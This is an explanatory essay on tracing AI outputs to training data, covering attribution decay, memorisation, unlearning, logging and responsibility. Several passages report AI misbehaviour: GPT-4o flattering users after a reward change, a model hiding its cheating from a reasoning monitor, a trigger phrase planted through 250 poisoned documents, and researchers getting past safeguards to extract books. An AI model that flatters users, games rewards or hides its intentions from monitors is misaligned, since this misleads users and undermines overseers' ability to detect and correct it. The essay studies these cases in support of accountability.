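When a commercial model misbehaves, its developers may look to the rewards used in training rather than for the documents responsible. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

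Rewards can also teach a model something its developers never wanted. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment on a model that cheated on programming tasks and often revealed this in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model kept cheating but hid its intention. Searching the training text for examples of concealment would not have found the cause, because the model learned to conceal from a rule for scoring its own attempts.

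Developers looking for a faulty reward or setting have far fewer possible causes to check than an attribution method does. An update may involve ten changes to the data and rewards, and developers who have kept the earlier version can undo them one at a time. Testing combinations is harder because ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes caused the flattery. It called its account an early assessment and did not name any one change that would have caused the flattery by itself.

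An explanation of this kind would let OpenAI repair the model, but it would not show which users' ratings had mattered, or how much. As with the tank photographs, knowing the general pattern may be enough, but it would not help a borrower whose record contained a mistyped postcode.

### A test that would settle it

Matlin and colleagues point out that different claims about data need different evidence. A high influence score doesn't show that anyone understands *why* the data mattered. Changing the data and getting the intended result doesn't show this either, since the change may have worked for a reason nobody thought of. The claim that a calculation has found the responsible data is narrower, and retraining can test it directly.

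A convincing test would use a model with billions of weights, trained from scratch on ordinary text with some invented facts mixed in. Before any retraining, researchers would choose several of the model's behaviours, use an attribution method to pick out a small group of documents for each, and predict how much the behaviour would change without them. They would then retrain the model once without each group. For comparison, they would retrain it without groups of the same size chosen by BM25 and at random, and repeat everything from several random starts. The method would pass if removing its groups changed the right behaviours by about the predicted amounts, and by clearly more than removing the comparison groups did.

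Nobody has published such a test, partly because of the cost. Dai and colleagues trained 270 small models, which took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. For a model that costs $10 million to train, testing one behaviour with three random starts would take twelve training runs and cost $120 million. Small models may be a reasonable substitute, since Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues found in 2025 that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways.

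If removing the documents the method picked did not change the model's behaviour, but removing some other small group did, the method would have missed the responsible data. Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models to tell a bad estimate from a bad hypothesis about the data. But if the behaviour stayed the same whichever small group the researchers removed, it would not depend on any small group of documents, so a better formula would not help.

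## Does a large model's output depend on any particular example?

An output cannot be traced to a few training examples if it doesn't depend on any particular ones. Dai and Gifford (2026) argue in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that this is often the case for image generators trained on a lot of data. They removed training data one source at a time, where a source could be a single image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. The more images a model had learned from, the less any of these removals changed the pictures it generated. They call this *attribution decay*.

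### Switching off everything that saw a source

A *diffusion model* makes a picture by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in small steps. At each step the model predicts which part of the picture is noise, and the software subtracts some of it.

An exact counterfactual test would normally require training a new model for every source. Dai and Gifford avoided this by building a *diffusion ensemble*, a set of separately trained diffusion models whose predictions are averaged at every step. They train a different half of the models on each source. To remove a source, they switch off the half trained on it and generate the picture again from the same noise. The remaining models were not trained on that source, so it has no influence on the new picture.

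With six components, for example, one painter's work might go to components 1, 2 and 3 and another's to 1, 2 and 4. Switching off 1, 2 and 3 removes the first painter's work but not the second's, which is still in component 4. This works for any two sources with different sets of three, because each set includes a component that the other lacks. There are 20 ways to choose three components out of six, so six components are enough to distinguish 20 sources. With 22 components and eleven for each source, the limit rises to 705,432 sources. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that most of the ensembles had 22 components. Training those 22 models made it unnecessary to train a new one for each of up to 50,000 sources.

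To measure how much a picture depends on any one source, Dai and Gifford regenerate it once for each source with that source removed, and then calculate

counterfactual radius = largest distance between the original picture and any of the regenerated ones

If removing each of three sources separately changes the picture by 2, 3 and 9 units, the picture's radius is 9, the largest of these changes. A small radius means no single source made much difference. Distance was measured in several ways, mainly by comparing the pictures pixel by pixel and by using another model to compare their content.

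They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrities' faces and artworks. The average radius followed an *inverse power law*, meaning that multiplying the number of images by some factor always divides the radius by a corresponding factor. If ten times as many images halved the radius, a hundred times as many would quarter it. On logarithmic scales, the size of the training set accounted for 85% of the variation in the pixel measure but only 59% in the content measure.

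They also checked the result without ensembles. They trained one ordinary diffusion model on 256 images of handwritten digits and another on 1,024, then retrained each model once for every image in its training set, leaving that image out. This made 1,282 models in all. The radius was again smaller with more data.

The ensemble probably exaggerates the effect of removing a source, because switching off half the components can change a picture even if the source did not matter. A small radius is therefore good evidence that the ensemble did not depend on any one source, but weaker evidence about commercial models. Half of an ensemble's components were not trained on a given image, and averaging in their predictions may dilute whatever the other half memorised. The check with ordinary models avoids this problem, but it covered only tiny sets of digits, whereas commercial image generators are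 trained on up to about a billion images.

### When resemblance misleads

Dai and Gifford also used the ensembles to test whether an output can be attributed to the training examples it resembles. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was *View of Castel Gandolfo*, by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed all of Jones's work, the model generated nearly the same picture. Jones's painting was like Cy's loan record, which resembled the applicant's but had no effect on the decision.

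To estimate how often this happens, they removed the source of each picture's closest match and checked whether the new picture still matched it best. If it did, the source had not been needed for the resemblance. Since switching off components can also change the closest match by chance, they compared the result with removing some other source:

false attribution rate = share of matches that survive removing the matched source ÷ share that survive removing another source

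If 60% of matches survived the first kind of removal and 80% survived the second, the rate would be 75%. The rate rose as the training sets grew.

### Why random groups matter less and less

One image is a smaller share of a large collection than of a small one, so removing it might matter less for that reason alone. Dai and Gifford therefore ran a version that kept this share constant, dividing a collection of digits at random into 96 groups and removing one group at a time. The radius still shrank when the training set grew from 256 images to 8,192.

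Removing a random 1% of the data changes even a simple average less when the dataset is larger. Suppose people's heights typically differ from the average by 10 cm. Removing one random person from a group of 100 typically moves the group's average by 0.1 cm. Removing 100 random people from a group of 10,000 moves it by only about 0.01 cm, because the 100 include tall and short people whose effects mostly cancel.

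Removing the tallest 100 people instead would lower the average by about 0.27 cm, or 27 times as much. A random group of digits, like a random group of people, resembles the whole collection, so the experiment does not show how a picture of a bridge would change if someone removed all the bridge pictures from the training data.

### From "no single source" to "no source"

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Zheng Dai argues that if an output stays the same without a piece of data, "that piece of data didn't affect the output". If this is true of every piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them.

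The first step of the argument fails when either of two causes would have been enough alone. Ana's and Bo's loan records were identical, for example, and the bank's decision would have changed only if both had been removed. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. It is a standard problem for theories that define a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened, including the theory in David Lewis's 1973 paper "Causation", which Dai and Gifford cite.

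The problem is worse with training data because popular material occurs many times. Suppose a film poster appears in 100 separate files and a model reproduces it perfectly. If each file counts as its own source, removing any one of them would barely change the output, so its counterfactual radius would be close to zero. By this measure, an exact copy could not be attributed to any file, although the 100 files together are plainly responsible for it.

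Dai and Gifford acknowledge in their preprint that they did not consider removing several sources at once, and their ensemble is poorly suited to it. With six components, removing one painter whose work went to components 1, 2 and 3 and another whose work went to 1, 2 and 4 leaves only components 5 and 6. This also removes anyone whose work went to 1, 3 and 4 or to 2, 3 and 4. Removing one painter in 1, 2 and 3 and another in 4, 5 and 6 leaves no model. Researchers could treat a pair of painters as a single source, but they would have to choose the pair before training.

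The journal paper limits its conclusion to single images, people and artists, and allows that larger groups may be traceable. MIT's announcement goes further than this evidence in saying of the link between a picture and its sources that "the connection itself has disappeared". Dai and Gifford suspect that the features a model needs recur in its training data, so that other examples make up for any that are missing. That would mean the connection is spread across many examples. If they are right, removing duplicates might make outputs easier to trace.

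Dai told The Art Newspaper, for example, that a model might still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* after its developers had removed all of Hockney's work from the data, because parodies and glimpses of the painting would remain (Yavuz, 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*). The output would then depend on Hockney's painting only through the pictures that other people had made from it.

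### Outputs that copy what the model learned from

Some outputs match a training example too closely for chance to explain. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe *memorisation* as training data leaving a strong enough imprint on the weights that the model may be able to reproduce it. Getting the model to reproduce that data is called *extraction*.

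Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* how they extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on 160 million pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and had the model generate 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. They recovered more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images, including photographs of individual people and company logos, from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.

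Dai and Gifford cite this work and put the rate of copying at about one image in a million. Ordinary use would probably produce fewer copies, because the search for copies concentrated on duplicated images, which are far more likely to be memorised. Such rare copying is compatible with attribution decay, which concerns the average image.

Stable Diffusion generated a recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorised because it was not close to any single training image. Presumably, removing one photograph of Obama from the training data would make no difference, but removing all of them would.

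Language models can memorise far longer works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, repeating this throughout the book. These probabilities are normally tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50).

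The table covers two novels in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It shows the share of each book that the model could reproduce, in 50-token pieces, with at least the stated probability.

| Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce, on average, only about 0.6% of the passages in the large collection the books came from, but it had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

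To check that these figures reflected memorisation, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on a novel published after the model's training. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion. A high probability for a long and distinctive passage is therefore strong evidence that the model learned the passage from some copy of the text.

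Commercial models can also reproduce nearly all of a book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get past safeguards in the Claude and GPT models and used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they had memorised. Most of their attempts on other books recovered at most 10% of the text.

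### Deleting a passage and its near-copies

Knowing that a model has memorised a passage does not identify the file it learned the passage from. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Obama, so the model had very likely learned them from other sources.

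In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such copies by retraining models. They first trained language models on 33.6 billion tokens and looked for 50-token passages that each model could complete when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion weights had memorised 151,598 such passages. They then deleted every exact copy of the memorised passages from the training data and trained again from scratch.

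The new models could still finish up to 40% of the deleted passages. In a random sample of these, every passage had near-duplicates in the training data that the deletion had missed because of small differences. The researchers then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more tokens in a row with a memorised passage. After that, the retrained models could finish only about 1%, and more of these were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

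This is the clearest evidence that an output can depend on a limited group of texts even when the model can produce it without the most obvious source. The strict filter probably also removed unrelated text that happened to share a common phrase, so the drop from 40% to 1% may not be entirely due to removing near-copies. The experiment covered only memorised passages, so it does not show whether an ordinary answer in fresh wording depends on an identifiable group of texts.

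*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found a similar effect in a model with 1.5 billion weights, which completed 74.4% of a set of test passages word for word although none had appeared in that form in its training data. The paper also tested how much repetition matters by putting the answers to test questions into the training data. Answers that appeared four times raised the model's score by about one percentage point, and answers that appeared 144 times raised it by 19 points.

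### Rare facts and small groups of documents

If a fact appears in only one document, and nothing else in the data implies it, a model that has learned the fact must have learned it from that document. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argues on theoretical grounds that models which sort things into categories need to memorise some individual examples to do well, because the data contain very few examples of many kinds of case. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of models that generate images.

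In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, TRAK did badly once each invented fact appeared in fifty documents. Repetition may partly explain this, because the model's answer may not have depended on any single document.

Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that a small group of documents can control what a model learns even in a large training run. They added texts about invented people and things to a run of 210 billion tokens, where the texts made up about 0.01% of the training data. Every thousand steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and adjusted how often the texts would appear. These adjustments kept the model's knowledge of the facts close to a level the researchers had chosen, and by the end the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly.

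In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that whether a model learned a planted behavior could depend more on the number of documents teaching it than on their share of the training data. The researchers planted documents that taught language models to produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had learned from more than twenty times as much text as the smallest.

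The effect of the 250 documents did not shrink as the amount of other text grew, so attribution decay does not apply to every kind of output. The effect presumably persisted because nothing else in the data taught the model how to respond to that phrase. Removing all 250 documents would have prevented the behaviour, but removing any one of them would probably have made no difference, so a test of one source at a time would not have identified any of them as a cause.

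### Matching an answer to training text

Anyone with the training data can find exact matches for parts of a model's output without calculating influence. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo language models, whose training data are public. It looks for stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the user documents that contain them. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds.

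OLMoTrace does not use the model's weights, so a match shows that the text was available to the model, not that the answer depended on it. Dependence is the only plausible explanation for a match as long as a page of *Harry Potter*, but the model might have put an eight-word phrase together from common patterns. The tool can also miss the near-copies that Liu and colleagues found, since it searches for exact wording.

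Developers with access to the data can trace a long, distinctive copied passage to its source text, though not always to a particular file. They can trace a rare fact to the few documents that state it, if the model could not have inferred it from others. They can also trace some unusual behaviours to a group of documents, though they may need to know roughly what to look for.

Most outputs are not of these kinds. Berdoz and colleagues point out that a piece of writing can combine facts, style and structure in a way that matches no single training example. Pictures can also be composites. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), diffusion models generate an image one small patch at a time. A patch of blue sky could presumably draw on thousands of photographs, any of which would do equally well. For such outputs, the evidence favours Dai and Gifford's view that no single example is responsible,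 but nobody has measured how large the responsible group would be.

### An experiment on language models

Dai and Gifford tested only image generators, and MIT says whether attribution also decays in large language models is an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to vary both the amount of training data and the size of the group of examples they remove.

To test whether a model's output depends on any particular example, designers could invent facts and state some in one document and others in 4, 16, 64 or 256 differently worded ones. They would mix the same invented documents into 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and train the same kind of model on each mixture. Then they would retrain each model without one, half or all of the documents about a fact, and measure how much less probable the right answer became.

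Bordt and Pawelczyk's method would greatly reduce the computation this requires. They ran ten experiments in a single training run and found that the experiments hardly affected each other. One retraining could likewise leave out documents about hundreds of unrelated facts. Each retraining would still have to be repeated from several random starts, because chance can hide the effect of one document. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random starts and 2,550 training runs of a small model to measure the effects of removing 50 passages one at a time from a training set of only 1,024.

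Invented facts would show how redundancy works when researchers control it, but researchers would also need to test ordinary outputs, such as an explanation of inflation or a story in a familiar style. For each output, they could sort the training data into groups of documents with similar content, remove the most relevant group, and retrain the model, enlarging the removed group until the output clearly changed. This would show that removing a group of a certain size is enough to change the output, though it would not identify the smallest such group.

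The important result would be how the group's size changes as the training data grow. If a few hundred documents were enough at every scale, developers could name a source for an ordinary output, even though no single document in it mattered. If the group had to grow in proportion to the data, attribution to groups would weaken too, and the output would depend on something as broad as everything the model had read about inflation.

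## Can a system that keeps learning keep its own record?

Every retraining experiment needs a fixed collection of data and a repeatable training run. A system that learns while people use it has neither unless its designers plan for them. The designers can preserve much of its history with a *lineage record*, a log of the data, model versions and settings behind each change. But no log contains what would have happened if the system had acted differently, which they may also need to know.

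### What an exact replay needs

To repeat a learning system's history exactly, engineers need the same records as for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's attribution method: the data in order, the starting weights, the learning rates, the code and the random choices. For the random choices, they can save just the *seeds*, the numbers from which the computer generated them. The list also includes:

- the same type of processor, or arithmetic that gives the same result on every type
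- a few saved versions of the model, with any running averages that the training method keeps
- the system's own outputs and what followed from them, such as clicks or repayments

Processors are on the list because computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. Different graphics processors split long sums differently, so the same training run can end with different weights.

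Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, overcame this for models of up to 117 million weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on a different machine, even one without a graphics processor, and get exactly the same result. They did this by fixing the order of every sum, which made training about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to imitate the graphics processor's rounding on an ordinary processor afterwards, without changing the original run. It covers matrix multiplication, the main operation in training.

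Repeating a run is much easier on the same kind of machine. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, trained an existing model with 2.8 billion weights a little further on one graphics processor, logging the order of the data, the seeds and the learning rates. A replay from the log took about as long as the original run and reproduced every weight. Not counting the training text, the log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model. But engineers have to set up the logging before training, because they cannot recover an unrecorded seed afterward.

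### Storage for a year of learning

Suppose an assistant the size of OPEN-1B learns from its users and updates its weights every minute. It has 1,000 conversations a minute, each 1,000 tokens long including its replies, and trains on all of them. Each token takes 4 bytes to store. A full saved state takes 10 bytes per weight, or 16.1 gigabytes in total, because the training method keeps two running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself.

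| What to keep | Storage for one year |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 2.1 terabytes |
| Order of the data, seeds and settings (10 kilobytes per update) | 0.005 terabytes |
| One saved state per day | 5.9 terabytes |
| Total | 8.0 terabytes |

This would fit on one large hard drive. Engineers don't need to save the state after every update, which would take about 8,500 terabytes. To recover the model that gave a certain answer in March, they can start from the previous day's saved state and repeat at most 1,440 updates. For a model with a trillion weights, the daily states would take up 3,650 terabytes a year, which is expensive but possible for a company that can train such a model.

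Lack of storage is therefore a poor excuse for losing the history of a system's weights. A bank that buys its model has a better excuse, because only the supplier could have kept that history. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider who has the training data but not the model can train a stand-in and calculate influence on that. This worked reasonably well when the stand-in had the same general design as the original, even if its size differed. It failed when the design was different, even if the outsider could query the original. A supplier that keeps its weights secret could still help its customers by disclosing the general design.

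### Choices the system never made

A perfect replay repeats how users responded to what the system did. As with the loan in example D, there is no record of how anyone would have responded to a video that the system never recommended.

Designers can recover some of this information by letting the system make some choices at random and recording the probabilities. Suppose a video service shows a cooking video to a random 10% of its users. If 100 people see it and 30 click, the service can estimate that 300 of all 1,000 users would have clicked, by counting each click ten times:

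estimated total = sum of (recorded result ÷ probability of the choice that led to it)

This gives an average, so it doesn't show what any particular user would have done. It also becomes unreliable over long sequences of choices. If the real system had a one-half chance of making each of the ten choices a changed system would have made, only about one recorded history in 1,024 contains all ten.

In a simulation, however, researchers can run the other path, so simulated robots and games are useful for studying attribution in *online reinforcement learning*, in which a system alternates between collecting experience and training on it. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided the feedback by looking at one round at a time. The data are fixed within a round, so they could score each record by whether it pushed the weights in a direction that improved performance. When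 they dropped harmful records in every round, the systems needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not clearly show what would have happened without a given record, because each record also affects what the system collects in later rounds.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the effects of records across several rounds. In a simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful over one round proved helpful over several. The paper's formula separates a record's effect on later weights, with the later data held fixed, from its effect on which data the system collects next. In the example with A, C and D, the effect on weights was 0.125 and the effect on data collection was 2.5, for a total of 2.625.

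Liu and colleagues then removed groups of records, let two simulated robots collect new experience, and compared the results with the formula's predictions. The correlations were only 0.19 and 0.22, though an older method that ignores later steps did worse, at 0.06 and 0.14. Including the effect of the removal on new data changed the correlations by no more than 0.001. They also proved that this effect grows slowly with the number of rounds if behaviour changes smoothly and the learning rate shrinks quickly enough.

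This is some reassurance that feedback need not outweigh everything else. But the test covered only two rounds, and with correlations this low, the formula could have missed a large effect. A bank that lends only to applicants above a certain score also breaks the smoothness assumption, since a tiny change in the score can decide whether a repayment record ever exists. Liu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows when the effect on new data becomes dominant.

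### Keeping the data apart

Designers can also build a system so that each piece of data affects only part of it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019; final version 2021) introduced the best-known design, SISA. SISA divides the training data into separate groups called *shards*, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove a record, designers retrain only the model that was trained on it. SISA also trains each model on its shard in slices and saves the model's state after each slice, so retraining can start just before the slice that contains the record.

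SISA also makes some tracing easy. Suppose a bank has 20 such models and 14 vote to refuse an applicant. Each past borrower's record can change at most one vote, so the bank can tell without an influence formula that no set of three or fewer records could have been decisive.

According to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), SISA with 20 shards removed 8 records from a set of shopping data 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. It was 2.45 times as fast for 18 records from a set of house-number photographs, and only 1.36 times as fast for 39 records from the large image collection ImageNet. Much of this decline occurs because a larger number of randomly scattered records falls into more shards. Eight records fall into about 7 of the 20 shards, while 39 fall into about 17, so nearly everything needs retraining.

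Using more shards makes each one quicker to retrain but leaves each model less data to learn from. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compared 5 shards with 200. On data about forests, the time to retrain one shard fell from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.6%. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 78.6%. These are modest losses on small tasks, and losses were larger in the original experiments on harder tasks. *SoK* (2026), a survey, concludes that later designs have reduced the conflict between efficient deletion and scale without removing it.

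One successor, *IDSISA* (2026), lets the models learn from each other's outputs, which makes them more accurate than SISA's. But a deletion may then require retraining every model that learned from the affected one. Any SISA system that learns in use has a similar problem, because the shards separate only the data it already has, not the new data its decisions help create. The bank's 20 models decide together who gets a loan, and the repayment records go into all the shards, so Ruth's record in shard 7 may affect which records arrive in shard 12.

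Larger parts are more practical for language models. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model trained on public text and freezes it. Each owner of a private collection then trains an extra module alongside it, and the finished system selects which modules to use for each token. Anyone running the system can remove a module, and everything the system learned from that collection, without further training. With modules for seven collections, including news and computer code, the system scored 41% higher on average than the public model alone. An engineer can test a whole collection's effect by switching off its module and asking the same question again. This is a cruder version of what Dai and Gifford did with their ensemble, and it cannot isolate the effect of a single document in a collection.

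Designers can keep individual documents outside the weights, in a store that the model searches before it answers. Deleting a document from the store removes it completely, and an engineer can check the effect in seconds. In *SILO Language Models* (2023), Sewon Min, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a model only on freely licensed text and put other text in such a store. On subjects the model's training had not covered, the store closed about 90% of the performance gap between this model and one trained on a broader mixture. This method requires a search for every answer, though, and the weights still contain whatever the model learned in training.

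The simplest design is to freeze the weights between versions. An assistant with four versions a year has four states to save, instead of the 525,600 it would have if it updated every minute, but it can be three months late in learning something new.

### How well unlearning works

*Machine unlearning* means removing the effect of data from a model that has already learned from it. Abdullah X did this exactly, by replaying the log with blank entries in place of the deleted records. With a random 5% of the records gone, the result matched a separate reference run in all 2.8 billion weights. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, hardly less than the original run's 3,183. It has to start before the first deleted record, and if the deleted records are scattered at random, the first probably comes early:

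expected share of the run to repeat ≈ number of deleted records ÷ (number of deleted records + 1)

One deletion means repeating half the run on average, and twenty mean repeating 95%.

Abdullah X also removed the same records from a smaller model's training data in three ways, which produced three different models: leaving the records' places blank, making the affected batches smaller, and repacking the remaining records into new batches. "The model without Tom's record" could therefore mean any of several models unless someone specifies how to remove the record.

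A replay would at least solve the problem that Tom's erasure caused for Ruth. If the bank replaced its model with one replayed without his record, it would still have all the data behind the new model and could test how Ruth's record affected it. The bank could not run this test for decisions the old model had made.

Most unlearning methods are approximate. They adjust the finished weights until the model seems to have forgotten, which takes far less computation. Abdullah X cites two 2025 studies that give reasons to doubt these methods. Du and colleagues found that language models could still leak private information after unlearning, and Xu and colleagues found that a little further training could quickly restore knowledge that seemed to be gone. This fits what Shone and Dunlap found in models trained to unlearn knowledge about hacking.

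The results also depend on how the model was trained. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that language models that went through the same training stages in different orders diverged as the same unlearning procedure was applied to them, at every learning rate tried. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds for image models and found that a method can look good with one seed and worse with another.

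Even the usual test of whether data has been removed from a model, a comparison with a model retrained without that data, requires good records. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, measured how similarly pairs of models represent their inputs, on a scale where 1 means identical. An original model and one retrained without some of the data scored 0.993 on average if both started from the same seed. Two retrained models with different seeds scored only 0.431, although the same data were missing from both. If the original seed is lost, the comparison would mostly measure random differences between seeds. Abdullah X adds, following work by Thudi and colleagues, that the weights alone cannot prove that a model never learned from a record. A company that says it has deleted someone's data therefore has to show the steps it took.

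### Rules that limit the change

Regulators have mostly responded by limiting how a system may change, without asking which data changed it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that safety certification applies to a particular version of a product, so continual learning causes the same trouble for approval as for testing. In 2022, Rueß made the related complaint that established safety engineering covers only deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings.

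The US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices, lets a manufacturer apply for some future changes in advance. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which lists the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, a plan might allow a program that reads X-rays to learn from a new make of scanner, as long as it still finds 95% of fractures in a fixed test. If the update passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application, and without anyone having to know which X-rays improved the program.

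The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include those banks use to assess people's credit. A system that changes substantially needs a new assessment, but changes the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied the 2021 proposal for the Act, which contained the same rule, and concluded that such a system may keep learning only if its provider can foresee how its performance will change. They thought this might be virtually impossible in some settings.

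The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company could therefore delete its hiring system's March logs in October. The logs are for monitoring risks, so they need not contain the seeds and saved states that a replay requires. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

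Vehicle regulators have been stricter. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that in 2021 a United Nations working group on automated vehicles reached a preliminary consensus against allowing vehicles to learn while in use, because this did not fit existing approval rules or expectations of safety. Manufacturers could still improve a fleet through updates that they train and test centrally. Cars of the same model would then behave alike, which they might not if each learned from the roads it drove on.

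These rules are sensible where the main worry is how a system will behave, since a regulator can test for that. They do little for an applicant who wants to know what led to her application being refused. But they do make a full lineage record much easier to keep, because there are far fewer approved versions than continual updates.

### An experiment with separate groups of users

To test how much of the training data's influence good logs can recover, researchers could randomly divide a video service's users into 20 groups and give each group its own copy of the recommendation system. Each copy would learn only from its own group. Ten copies would start with a particular set of 1,000 examples in their training data, and the other ten would start without it. The researchers would use only the logs from the first ten copies to predict how the other ten would differ from them after three months.

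If the predictions were right, poor record-keeping would be the main reason designers of such systems lose track of their data. If the two sets of copies differed much more than predicted, the feedback would be having effects that the logs don't show. If copies that started with the same data differed from each other as much as from the rest, nobody could separate the effect of the records from chance, however complete the logs were. A simulated version would cost much less and could extend Liu and colleagues' test from two rounds to hundreds, but simulated users might not react as real ones do.

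## Do responsibility and the law need the trace?

When a learning system harms someone, its designers may be unable to say which data taught it to behave that way. Someone may still fairly answer for the harm, though some people conclude otherwise. Blame, compensation and copyright disputes each depend on different facts, only some of which concern the influence of training data.

### Blame for a machine that nobody controls

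*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame. It starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally hands over control through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The user is then responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

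Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower while people use it. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning algorithm, but the elevator has since adjusted itself to the building, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. Better engineering would not remove all such mistakes, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias calls the result a *responsibility gap* and thinks traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close it.

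Tracing the data would not close the responsibility gap either. If engineers later found that the elevator had picked up the habit during a week-long conference on another floor, they could explain the delay, but nobody could have foreseen it. By Matthias's standard the manufacturer would still be blameless, because his argument rests on a lack of control beforehand.

Critics often reply that designers chose to sell a machine they could not fully predict, and can be held responsible for that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in his footnotes. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, though there may have been no safer kind to sell.

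The concession narrows the gap a good deal. A manufacturer that cannot predict individual journeys can still measure how often people wait half an hour, set a maximum wait, and let the building's staff switch to a fixed schedule. Failing to do these things is ordinary carelessness. The gap then covers only harm done by machines that people designed, tested and supervised with reasonable care. Societies already deal with accidents that are nobody's fault, and Matthias himself mentions that they use taxes and insurance to spread the cost.

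### Answering to the people affected

Mark Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* assumes that only humans can be responsible, because AI systems lack free will and awareness. It also argues that people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it, and that those who made the decision owe them an answer. A bank that cannot tell an applicant why it refused her has not met this obligation, even if the refusal was correct.

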